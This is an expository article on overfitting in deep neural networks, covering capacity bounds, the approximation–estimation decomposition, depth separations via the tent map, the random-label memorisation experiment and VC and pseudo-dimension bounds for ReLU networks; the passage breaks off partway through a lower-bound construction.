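# Overfitting in deep networks: how added layers raise the risk and how capacity control contains it

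## What overfitting and capacity mean

Overfitting occurs when a model fits features peculiar to its training set, which increases its error on new data. Every sample contains regularities that will recur and accidents that won't, such as a mislabelled photograph or a smudge on three images of the digit 7. A model that is flexible enough can fit both. Statisticians knew the problem long before deep learning, usually from curves with so many adjustable coefficients that they pass through every noisy point and swing wildly in between. The problem arises on a larger scale in deep neural networks because they often have more adjustable parameters than training examples, and each added layer brings more. The traditional remedy is to limit the model's capacity, meaning how many different patterns it could fit.

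### What a network computes and what training minimises

A feedforward neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for a label. It works in L layers. Layer l multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weight matrix W_l, and then applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative entries into zero and leaves the rest alone: σ(z) = max(0, z). The whole network is then a chain:

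f(x) = W_L σ(W_(L−1) ⋯ σ(W_2 σ(W_1 x)) ⋯ )

The last layer normally has no ReLU, so that scores can be negative. Most networks also add a constant, the bias, to each entry after the multiplication, though formulas often omit it. Without σ, the matrices would multiply out to a single matrix, and depth would add nothing. L is the network's depth, and the number of units in a layer is its width. A three-layer network that takes a 28-by-28 image (784 numbers), has width 100 and returns one score has 78,500 + 10,100 + 101 = 88,701 parameters, counting biases. N is the total number of parameters.

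To train the network, an engineer collects n examples with known answers and picks a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer. Training minimises the average loss over the n examples. An algorithm computes how this average would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In classification, the aim is to reduce the fraction of wrong answers, but a slight change in the weights usually leaves that fraction unchanged, so the loss is usually a smooth substitute for it.

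A network is useful only if it predicts well on new examples from the same source, because we already know the answers to the training examples. The generalisation gap is the network's error on new examples minus its error on the training data. Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case of a predictor that only memorises its training set. Its training error is zero, but it may do little better than guessing on new data.

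A network overfits only when fitting the training data more closely raises its error on new data, so a large gap between the two errors is not enough. For example, a network with no training errors and 10% errors on new data has a gap ten times larger than one with 12% and 13%, but it performs better on new data. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, use "overfitting" to mean a very close fit, harmful or not. Here the word implies harm, and the neutral term for fitting the training data exactly, noise included, is interpolation. Regularisation is any change to training that aims to lower error on new data rather than on the training data.

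The hypothesis class, H, is the set of all functions that a given architecture can compute as its weights vary within stated limits. Capacity is a property of this set, not of any one trained network. Halving the network's width or capping the size of its weights shrinks H.

Capping the weights requires a way to measure their size. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a two-by-two matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the Frobenius norm is 5 and the spectral norm is 4. The analogous measure for a function is its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the output to change in the input. Fitting noisy labels often requires sharply different outputs for nearly identical inputs, which a function with a small Lipschitz constant cannot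 give.

The ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms. Three layers of spectral norm 2 give at most 8. The true constant may be much lower, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. Norms of single layers can also be misleading, because multiplying W_1 by ten and dividing W_2 by ten (biases aside) changes both Frobenius norms but not the function the network computes.

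### Where the error comes from

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split a trained model's error into parts that respond differently to the size of H. Write R(f) for the error of f on new data, and compare four functions: f*, the best predictor possible; f_H, the best one in H; f_n, the function in H with the lowest training error; and f̂, the function that training actually returned. Then

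R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f_H) − R(f*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_H)] + [R(f̂) − R(f_n)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from working within H. The second is the estimation error, which comes from choosing with n examples instead of unlimited data. The third is the optimisation error, which comes from an imperfect search.

A richer function class H improves approximation, since it still contains the best function from the smaller class. It typically worsens estimation, because more functions can fit the sample well by chance. More data reduces the estimation error but doesn't change the approximation error. Bottou and Bousquet list no typical effect of a larger H on optimisation error, only a longer computing time. In deep learning, a larger class often helps optimisation, and Bartlett and colleagues note that training appears to become much easier once a network has far more parameters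 than examples.

Overfitting belongs to the estimation term, but the optimisation term can offset it. Since f_n minimises error on the training data, a search that stops short of f_n may find a function with lower error on new data, which makes the optimisation term negative. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead measure optimisation error on the training data, where it cannot be negative. Statisticians often use a related split into bias and variance, which *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes as similar in character to approximation and estimation but not identical.

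### The simplest capacity bound

A large enough class of classifiers can contain one that fits the training data by luck. If 1,024 classifiers answer yes or no at random on ten training examples, on average one of them gets all ten right, although it will still be wrong half the time on new data. Its training error of zero comes from choosing the luckiest of 1,024 random guessers.

Let H contain a finite number |H| of functions, and let the examples be independent draws from one fixed source. For a function f chosen before seeing the data, the training error is an average of n independent outcomes, so by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that the gap is at least t is at most e^(−2nt²). With n = 10,000 and t = 0.02, this bound is about 1 in 3,000.

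The inequality does not cover a function that training picked because it did well on those same examples. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) puts the difficulty, Hoeffding's inequality makes the unlucky training sets rare for each function, but each function may have different ones. The repair is to assume the worst, that the unlucky sets never overlap, and add up their probabilities. The chance that any function in H has a gap of t or more is then at most |H| e^(−2nt²). Set this equal to a small tolerated failure probability δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

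gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

For a class of a million functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the gap is at most √(16.8 / 20,000) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. For a single function fixed in advance, the bound would be 1.2 points. If the class grows to a trillion functions, |H| is squared but its logarithm only doubles, and the bound rises to 3.9 points. Bringing it back to 2.9 requires about 18,200 examples. Doubling a network's parameters squares the number of possible networks in the same way, because each parameter takes one of a fixed number of stored values.

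A bound like this, which holds for every function in a class at once, is called a uniform convergence bound. It therefore applies to whichever function training picks, by whatever method. It also limits the estimation error. If every function's training error is within ε of its true error, then the true error of f_n is at most 2ε higher than that of f_H, because the training error of f_n can be up to ε too low and that of f_H up to ε too high. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) also gives the converse, that minimising training error reliably leads to the best function in the class as data accumulates only if uniform convergence holds. This is why the theory has to consider the worst case.

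The same formula gives a very different result for the small network described earlier. Neyshabur points out that any class in practical use is finite, because computers store weights with finite precision. At 32 bits per weight, 88,701 parameters allow at most 2^(32 × 88,701) networks, so ln|H| is about 1.97 million. With 60,000 training images, the gap is at most 4.05, or 405 percentage points. No error rate exceeds 100%, so the bound is true but useless. Such a bound is called vacuous; *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a digit classifier will err less than 500% of the time. Reducing the bound to 10 percentage points would take about 98 million training images.

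The bound is crude because it counts two networks as different even if they agree on every image they will ever be given. Finer measures depend on the labellings a class can produce rather than the number of functions in it, and they also work for infinite classes. One such measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of yes/no classifiers can label in every possible way.

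### The U-shaped curve and structural risk minimisation

As H grows, training error falls and the capacity term rises, so their sum can have a minimum. Suppose there are four classes, each containing the one before, with 10,000 examples and a 5% total risk of failure split equally among the classes. The training errors below are invented for illustration, and the other values are calculated from the formula.

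| Functions in the class | Lowest training error | Capacity term (points) | Guaranteed error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10² | 20% | 2.1 | 22.1% |
| 10⁶ | 10% | 3.0 | 13.0% |
| 10²⁴ | 6% | 5.5 | 11.5% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 5% | 10.8 | 15.8% |

The last column traces the classical U. On the left side the model underfits, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes as approximation error falling faster than estimation error rises. On the right side the balance reverses and the model overfits. Textbooks draw the same shape for test error, and Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes one widely used text as warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". The arithmetic doesn't establish this, because the table shows a U only in a guaranteed upper limit on the error. The actual error may take another shape, and in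 large networks it often falls again beyond the classical curve.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis turned the trade-off into a procedure called structural risk minimisation, which they set out in a 1974 book. One arranges the functions into nested classes of increasing capacity, finds the function with the lowest training error in each, and keeps the one with the smallest sum of training error and capacity term. In the table, that function comes from the class of 10²⁴. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues (1991), in *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, describe the method as tuning a classifier's capacity to the amount of training data. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the capacity terms are valid uniform bounds, the selected function's excess error is at most the approximation error plus twice the capacity term of whichever class makes that sum smallest. Not knowing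 the right capacity in advance therefore adds little error.

In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik proposed several ways to build the nested classes for neural networks. One can add hidden units step by step, keep the architecture fixed and raise a limit on the size of the weights, or blur the input by a decreasing amount. For suitable losses, limiting the size of the weights is equivalent to adding a multiple of their squared norm to the training loss, which is called weight decay.

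Vapnik reported results on handwritten and printed postal digits, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples. A five-layer network trained only to minimise training error got 5.1% of the test digits wrong. The same architecture had an error rate of 4.1% with a special form of weight decay and 3.95% with smoothed inputs, while people get roughly 2.5% wrong. One percentage point is about twenty test digits, so the two controlled versions differ by about three. The experiment supports capacity control in general, but the difference is too small to rank the two methods.

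A nested class either includes a function or excludes it, but the underlying argument does not need such a sharp boundary. Wilson gives a version of the finite-class bound in which each function h receives a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data. The weights add up to 1, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. Equal weights give the original formula. Unequal weights make the bound tight for favoured functions and loose for the others, so it stays tight even for an enormous class as long as training ends on a function with a high weight. Regularisation can then favour some functions without ruling any out.

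Wilson tests the idea on polynomials in one variable, using a penalty that is larger for higher-power terms. Across three problems and a range of sample sizes, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a plain 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one. The penalty favours smooth curves, which helped because simple curves described much of the data well. It would have hurt on data that simple curves describe poorly.

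## How added layers enlarge what a network can fit

As Hu, Chu and colleagues explain in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021), a deeper network can compute everything that a shallower network of the same width can, because the extra layers can copy their input. Widening a layer also enlarges the set of functions a network can compute, since each new unit adds its output to that of its neighbours. A new layer instead acts on everything the earlier layers have computed, and its effect can multiply theirs.

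### Folding the input

The smallest example takes a single number x between 0 and 1. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the tent map:

T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2)

Only the first unit is active up to x = 1/2, and T rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2. Past 1/2 the second unit is also active, so the slope becomes 2 − 4 = −2 and T falls back to 0. The map folds the interval at its midpoint and stretches the folded half back to full length, so the inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both map to 0.6.

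The result then goes into a second tent map. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second map produces a complete tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, and the second map produces another tent. Two maps in sequence therefore give two tents with four straight pieces, three maps give eight pieces, and k maps give 2^k pieces from 2k units.

A network with one hidden layer of 2k units produces at most 2k + 1 pieces, because its output is a weighted sum of units with one kink each. For k = 10 that is 21 pieces, against 1,024 for the deep network, although both networks have 61 parameters, counting biases. The one-layer network would need at least 1,023 units to match the deep one. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) gives the general rule that adding a function with a pieces to one with b pieces yields at most a + b pieces,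 while feeding one into the other can yield a × b.

The folds can also classify 2^k points spaced evenly along the interval, starting at 0, with labels that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The k-fold network outputs exactly the right label at every point, so ten folds classify all 1,024 points correctly. By Telgarsky's counting argument, any function with 21 pieces gets at least 30% of them wrong, because its predicted label can switch only a few times while the true labels change from each point to the next.

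A network that fits 1,024 alternating labels with 61 parameters can fit few other patterns, so it is poorly suited to memorising noise. With fifteen folds, a network can fit 32,768 alternating labels using 91 parameters. At 32 bits each, those parameters have at most 2^2,912 settings, but there are 2^32,768 ways to label the points, so the network cannot fit almost every random labelling. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proves more generally that once there are more than about 8NL² random labels, times a logarithmic factor, every function in the class gets at least a quarter of them wrong with high probability. Depth can therefore increase the number of oscillations exponentially, but it increases the amount of arbitrary noise a network can store only polynomially, even with constructions such as bit extraction, which packs many labels into the digits of one weight.

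### What shallow networks cannot match

Telgarsky's 2016 paper also uses the folds to prove a depth separation, meaning that some functions need few units in a deep network but an extremely large number in a shallow one. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that differs by at least 1/64, on average over the unit cube, from any ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2^k units. The deep network computes the tent map folded k³ + 4 times, and the proof shows that the shallow networks cannot oscillate often enough to follow it.

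The theorem is weak for small k. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units, while the theorem only rules out ten-layer networks with up to 1,024. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network needs over a million. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) raises the minimum size of the shallow network from about 2^k to about 2^(k²) in the same setting, but only for ReLU units. Telgarsky's proof covers many other kinds.

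A single extra layer can be enough. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, consider inputs with d coordinates. They construct a function that a three-layer network computes with a width of order d^(19/4), and they prove that no two-layer network gets closer to it than a fixed error unless its width grows exponentially with d. (A 2026 review, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, counts only hidden layers and so describes the same result as two layers against one.)

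Their function is approximately radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A three-layer network can approximate this function easily. Its first hidden layer approximates the square of each coordinate, the next weights add up the squares, and the second hidden layer applies a function of one variable to the sum. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019) gives the intuition for why two layers struggle. A two-layer network is a sum of functions that each vary in only one direction, while a radial function varies in all of them. In high dimensions, a modest number of units cannot cover all those directions. The proof makes this precise by comparing the frequencies in the two functions. The two-layer network's frequencies lie in thin tubes through the origin, one per unit, while the radial function's frequencies are spread evenly over spheres that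 the tubes barely intersect.

Eldan and Shamir measure the error under an input distribution that they designed for the proof, and they leave the constants unspecified, so the theorem does not give the input dimension d at which the gap starts to matter in practice. But the Lipschitz constant of their hard function grows only polynomially with d, whereas each fold in the tent construction doubles the slope.

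These results imply that added depth can either raise or lower the risk of overfitting. Deep networks can represent sharply varying functions that shallow networks of similar size cannot, and some of these functions will fit chance patterns in the training data. But if the true pattern needs depth, a shallow network must be enormous to capture it, and Eldan and Shamir note that such a network would be highly prone to overfitting.

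### How layer norms multiply

Added layers can also make a network's output change more steeply with its input. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so modest factors can compound. Twenty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.5 can together stretch them by up to 1.5^20, or about 3,300, so two inputs 0.001 apart may produce outputs 3.3 apart. With a factor of 0.9 per layer, the product is only 0.12.

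Suppose two nearly identical photographs lie 0.01 apart, an annotator has mislabeled one of them, and the network's outputs must differ by 1 to match both labels. The function then needs a slope of at least 100 between them. A single layer would need to produce that whole slope, but twenty layers can reach it if each contributes a factor of 1.26, so no individual weight matrix has to look unusual.

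In the tent network, the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms far overstates the steepness. For ten folds, the product is 102,400,000, while the Lipschitz constant is exactly 2^10 = 1,024. Each fold combines a weight of 2 with a weight of −4. The norm covers the case where both push the output the same way, but on actual inputs either the first acts alone or the two partly cancel. Telgarsky warns in the 2015 paper that an analysis built on Lipschitz constants can erase the benefits of depth, because it treats a steep function as highly complex even when few units can compute it.

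### Memorising random labels

The constructions so far use hand-picked weights. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) settled by experiment whether ordinary training can make ordinary networks memorise noise. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and replaced every training label with a random one. The labels then had no connection to the pictures, so no method could beat 10% accuracy on new images. The team trained several standard networks on this data without retuning anything.

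The networks were small versions of the image classifiers Inception and AlexNet, along with two fully connected networks with hidden layers of 512 units. In the table, "regularisation" means weight decay, plus randomly cropped training images for Inception and AlexNet. The random-label runs used neither.

| Network | Parameters | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy | True labels, test accuracy without regularisation | True labels, test accuracy with regularisation |
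|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% | 89.05% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% | 81.22% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% | 53.35% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% | 50.39% |

Every network memorised almost all of the random labels, and training took only slightly longer than on the true ones. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels. With weight decay and dropout, it still learned 91.18%.

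Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap. Their own data include an exception to the claim that it is not sufficient, since AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels. Whether it is necessary depends on the dataset. Switching off regularisation lowered Inception's test accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, test accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80% while training accuracy was 99.53%, a gap of about 40 points. Few engineers would say the network had generalised well, although its test accuracy was still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

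*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment is evidence against the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of the hypothesis class, even if the whole class is vast. If the reachable part were simple, training error on random labels would have been high, and it was not.

This result depends less on depth than its fame suggests, since a network with a single hidden layer also memorised more than 99% of the labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points with d coordinates, which comes to 102,352 weights for their CIFAR-10 setup. The construction projects the points onto a line and gives each point a unit whose kink lies just before it. The first unit's weight sets the output at the first point. The second unit is zero there, so its weight can set the output at the second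 point without changing the first, and so on. The same idea works with L layers of width about n/L, so depth can replace width.

### Two ways extra layers can hurt

Deeper networks have often had higher training error than shallower ones, although this should never happen if the deeper class contains the shallower one. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that a plain 56-layer network had higher training and test error on CIFAR-10 than a plain 20-layer one. On ImageNet, a plain 34-layer network had a validation error of 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one, and its training error was higher throughout training.

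The deeper networks had higher training error as well as higher test error than the shallower ones, so overfitting does not explain their worse results. The 34-layer network could have matched the 18-layer one by copying its layers and making the remaining ones pass their input through unchanged. Training did not reach that solution, even with three times as many steps. This is optimisation error in Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition.

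He and colleagues responded with residual networks, or ResNets. A short stack of layers computes a correction F(x) and adds it to its own input, giving x + F(x). The stack can then easily pass its input through unchanged, because F only has to be zero. With this change, which adds no parameters, the 34-layer network reached 25.03% validation error, against 27.88% for the 18-layer network.

Once the optimisation problem was solved, something closer to overfitting appeared. On CIFAR-10, test error fell steadily from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110 layers (1.7 million parameters). A 1,202-layer version with 19.4 million parameters had a similar training error to the 110-layer network, below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, saying the network was unnecessarily large for such a small dataset.

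The difference is about 150 of the 10,000 test images. That is well outside the run-to-run variation of the 110-layer network, which averaged 6.61% over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.16. The explanation is less certain, because He and colleagues did not test it by adding stronger regularisation, such as dropout or the later method of stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. The networks also differ in both depth and parameter count, so the comparison does not show which of the two raised the error.

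Some optimisation trouble may also remain. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) reports that the original ResNet's training loss on CIFAR gets worse between 164 and 1,001 layers, and that networks of 2,000 layers do not start to converge. Those networks used a different building block from the 1,202-layer network, so both findings can be right. But a near-zero training error does not prove that optimisation went equally well, because the loss still depends on how confident the network is in its correct answers. The training loss is therefore the better check when a deeper network does worse.

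### Weighing a layer's gain against its cost

How much depth a dataset can support depends on how quickly the approximation error falls and the estimation error rises as layers are added. *Why and When Deep is Better than Shallow* (Sonoda, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) studies both errors in a model where the input is a point in a space of states, each hidden layer moves it to another point, and an output layer computes the answer from the final point. The model fixes the set of allowed layers and varies only how many are chained together, so it compares deep networks with shallower ones built from the same set of layers and does not address whether depth beats width.

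They prove that the statistical penalty for depth depends on the logarithm of the number of distinguishable functions that the chains produce. How fast this number grows depends on the layers. Their smallest example uses three pairs of ReLU maps on the interval from 0 to 1 and treats two functions as different only if they differ by more than about 0.01.

In the first pair, both maps shrink distances by a factor of four. After four layers the starting point affects the result by at most 1/256, so further layers don't increase the count. The second pair shifts the input by two different steps. The result depends on how many of each shift there are, not their order, and the count grows with the square of the depth. In the third pair, each map magnifies part of the interval twentyfold and sends the rest to a constant. Here the order does matter, and the count roughly doubles with every layer,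 even though the architecture is the same in all three cases.

For general layers in a bounded space, capacity grows at most polynomially with depth, because it depends on the product of the layer norms only through its logarithm. A product of 3,300 therefore counts as about 8. In an unbounded space, capacity can grow with the full product, because activations can spread further apart with every layer. Bounded activation functions or normalisation layers prevent this.

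The depth that best balances approximation error against estimation error grows with the amount of data. If the approximation error falls as 1/L² and the estimation error rises as √(L/n), the best depth is proportional to n^(1/5), so a hundred times more data raises it by a factor of about 2.5. Adding layers past this depth makes the error bound worse. If the layers shrink distances, however, the estimation term stops growing with depth, and extra layers don't worsen the bound.

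These results describe the hypothesis class, the set of functions a network can represent. Hu and colleagues call the richness of this class expressive capacity, and the complexity of a single trained network effective complexity. The formula ax² + bx + c can give any parabola, but with a = 0 it gives a straight line. Likewise, training may leave most of a deep network's capacity unused. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, considers it unlikely that gradient descent finds constructions like the repeated tent map, and cites evidence that networks near their random starting weights have far fewer linear pieces than their depth allows. The data also matter. One Inception network memorised 50,000 random labels, while another with the same architecture classified almost 86% of new images correctly. The only difference was that the second was trained on true labels.

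## Pseudo-dimension: counting the patterns a network can fit

The finite-class bound depends on the number of functions in the class, whereas Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the labellings those functions can produce. There are 2^n ways to label n examples yes or no, and a class has high capacity if it can produce most of them.

### Shattering points with a line

A class of functions shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. For example, consider the class of classifiers that draw a straight line in a plane and answer yes on one side of it. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings. A line can leave all three corners on the same side or separate any one of them from the other two. Each of these four splits gives two labellings, depending on which side is yes, so the class shatters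 the three points.

Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. If the four form a convex quadrilateral, a line cannot separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle made by the other three, a line cannot separate it from them. The largest set this class can shatter therefore has three points, so the VC dimension of the class is 3. A line cannot give three points in a row the labels yes, no, yes, but the dimension is still 3 because only one set of three needs to be shattered. With d inputs instead of two, the VC dimension is d + 1.

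Once the number of points exceeds a class's VC dimension, the share of possible labellings that the class can produce falls quickly. A line can produce at most 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points, and at most 9,902 of the roughly 10^30 labellings of a hundred. The growth function Γ(n) is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on any n points. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, covers the Sauer–Shelah lemma: a class of VC dimension D has Γ(n) ≤ (en/D)^D once n is at least D, where e is about 2.718. Because the exponent is D instead of n, Γ(n) grows at most polynomially with n.

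Γ(n) can then replace the number of functions in the bound for finite classes. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give a bound of √(2 ln Γ(n) / n) on the largest gap in the class, averaged over training samples. For lines in the plane and 10,000 examples, the bound is 6.1 percentage points, even though there are infinitely many lines.

Networks usually output scores, and pseudo-dimension extends shattering to functions with real-valued outputs. Suppose each input in a set has its own fixed threshold. A class of functions shatters the set if, for every yes/no pattern, some function in the class exceeds the threshold at exactly the yes inputs. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter with suitable thresholds.

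The functions ax + b have pseudo-dimension 2 because their graphs can pass above or below thresholds at two inputs in all four combinations, but no thresholds at three inputs allow all eight. If the middle threshold lies on or above the segment joining the outer two, no line can exceed it while staying below the outer two. If it lies below the segment, no line can stay under it while exceeding the outer two.

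VC dimension and pseudo-dimension can differ greatly. Functions with positive outputs classify every input as yes, so the class of all such functions has VC dimension 0, but its pseudo-dimension is infinite. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, treat the two as equal for a network with a fixed architecture. The pseudo-dimension is at least as large, because VC dimension is the special case in which every threshold is zero. For the other direction, adding an input that carries the threshold r and connecting it directly to the output lets the network compute f(x) − r. The sign of this output shows whether f(x) exceeds r, so the enlarged network shatters, in the yes/no sense, any set that the original shatters with thresholds. Strictly, this argument compares the original with a network that has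 one more weight, but the extra weight makes no difference to the bounds for large networks. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022) use the same comparison to bound the pseudo-dimension in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*.

### One parameter with unlimited capacity

In the examples so far, the dimension equals the number of adjustable coefficients. The functions sin(ax), which have a single parameter a, are an exception. Suppose a classifier answers 1 when sin(ax) is positive and 0 otherwise. The key lemma, from a University of Washington (2026) homework sheet, is that if a = 2^m π, the answer for an x between 0 and 1 is the opposite of the m-th binary digit of x, provided the digits from that place on are not all zero.

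One can therefore shatter a set of points by writing the labellings into the points' binary digits. Two points have four labellings. For x₁ = 0.78125, which is 0.11001 in binary, and x₂ = 0.65625, which is 0.10101, setting a to 2π, 4π, 8π and 16π gives the labels (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The same construction works for any number of points, so the VC dimension is infinite.

The points don't have to be this contrived. In *sin(ωx) Can Approximate Almost Every Finite Set of Samples*, Harman, Kulkarni and Narayanan prove that for inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1 and any target values between −1 and 1, with probability one some frequency ω fits all the targets as closely as desired.

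*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the sine class to distinguish capacity from parsimony. It notes that the VC dimension of polynomials rises with their degree, so counting parameters works for them. The sine class's infinite VC dimension also depends on unlimited precision. Shattering ten points with the recipe requires a frequency of 2^1024 π, whereas a parameter stored in 32 bits has at most 2^32 settings, so the class cannot shatter more than 32 points.

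### How the dimension depends on depth

For networks with piecewise-linear activations, such as the ReLU, Bartlett and colleagues found that the dimension is not proportional to the number of parameters either. If d(N, L) is the largest VC dimension of any such network with N parameters and L layers, then for some constants c and C

c · N L log(N/L) ≤ d(N, L) ≤ C · N L log N

The two bounds are nearly the same size unless the number of layers is close to the number of parameters. Earlier work had left a wider gap, with lower bounds of order NL and N log N and an upper bound of order NL log N + NL². The lower bound holds for specially built architectures, so a given network may have a smaller pseudo-dimension.

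The role of depth changes with the activation function. The table gives the order of the dimension, leaving out constants.

| Activation | Example | Order of the VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant | a unit that outputs only 0 or 1 | N log N |
| Piecewise linear | ReLU | between N L log(N/L) and N L log N |
| Piecewise polynomial | the square of a ReLU | between N L log(N/L) and N L² + N L log N |
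| Sine | sin(ax) | infinite, even for N = 1 |

Infinite capacity is rare in practice. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) prove in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* that every fixed feedforward architecture made of standard parts needs only a finite number of examples for uniform convergence, even if its weights can be arbitrarily large. Their condition excludes functions that oscillate forever, such as sine. Because nearly every architecture has this guarantee, they consider it too coarse for choosing between architectures.

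Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, use attention layers, which let each position in the input sequence draw on others. Their dimension can therefore also depend on the sequence length T. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) show that the dimension is at most of order N L log(TN), close to the ReLU result, for a simplified attention that copies only from the best-matching positions. Practical transformers use softmax attention, a smooth weighted average over all positions. For these, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, bound the dimension by a multiple of T⁴ for a fixed architecture. Their best lower bound grows only in proportion to T, so the true dependence on length is still open.

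### The upper bound: counting sign patterns

The proof of the upper bound fixes n inputs and counts how many different labellings the network can produce as its N weights vary.

The main tool is Hugh Warren's limit on how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can have. The case of one variable shows why there is a limit. Ten polynomials of degree 2 cross zero at no more than 20 points, which cut the line into at most 21 intervals. Each interval and each crossing point gives one pattern, so the ten signs can form at most 41 patterns out of 1,024. In general, m polynomials of degree at most q in N variables, with m at least N, have at most 2(2emq/N)^N sign patterns.

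For a fixed input, a ReLU network's output is a polynomial in its weights within any region of weight space where no unit switches on or off, but not across the whole space. For example, with x = 1, the network w₃σ(w₁x) + w₄σ(w₂x) outputs w₁w₃ + w₂w₄ where w₁ and w₂ are both positive, and w₁w₃ where only w₁ is positive. The signs of w₁ and w₂ divide the weight space into four regions, and the output follows one polynomial in each.

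The proof makes this division layer by layer. The input to each first-layer unit is linear in that layer's weights, so Warren's limit caps the number of on/off patterns across all units and all n examples. Within a region where that pattern is fixed, the input to each second-layer unit is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights of the first two layers. The signs of these polynomials divide the region again. At layer l, the polynomials have degree at most l and involve all the weights in layers 1 through l. The total number of labellings after the last layer is at most the product of all these counts.

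If the network shatters the n inputs, this product must be at least 2^n. The product grows only as a power of n, so 2^n eventually exceeds it, and the value of n where this happens bounds the VC dimension. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) applies a short version of this argument directly to pseudo-dimension.

This power is the sum over layers of the number of weights up to and including that layer. A weight in the first layer appears in the polynomials of all L layers and adds L to the sum, while a weight in the last layer adds 1. Bartlett and colleagues divide the sum by N to get the effective depth, so the upper bound becomes the effective depth times N times a logarithm.

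The digit classifier with 78,500, 10,100 and 101 parameters in its three layers has an effective depth of 2.88. With these counts reversed, it would be 1.12. So at equal N and L, parameters near the input raise the bound more than parameters near the output.

The table's other rows follow from the same count. A piecewise-constant unit outputs only a few fixed values, so the polynomials at each layer involve only that layer's own weights. Each weight therefore counts once, and the bound does not depend on depth. With squared ReLUs, the polynomials' degree roughly doubles at each layer, so its logarithm grows in proportion to L and adds the second factor of L.

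### The lower bound: labels in the digits of a weight

Proving the matching lower bound requires a network that shatters about N L log(N/L) points. The construction refines bit extraction and uses A × B points, one for each pair (j, i) with j between 1 and A and i between 1 and B. The input for each pair consists of two lists that are all zeros except for a single 1, at position j in the first list and position i in the second.

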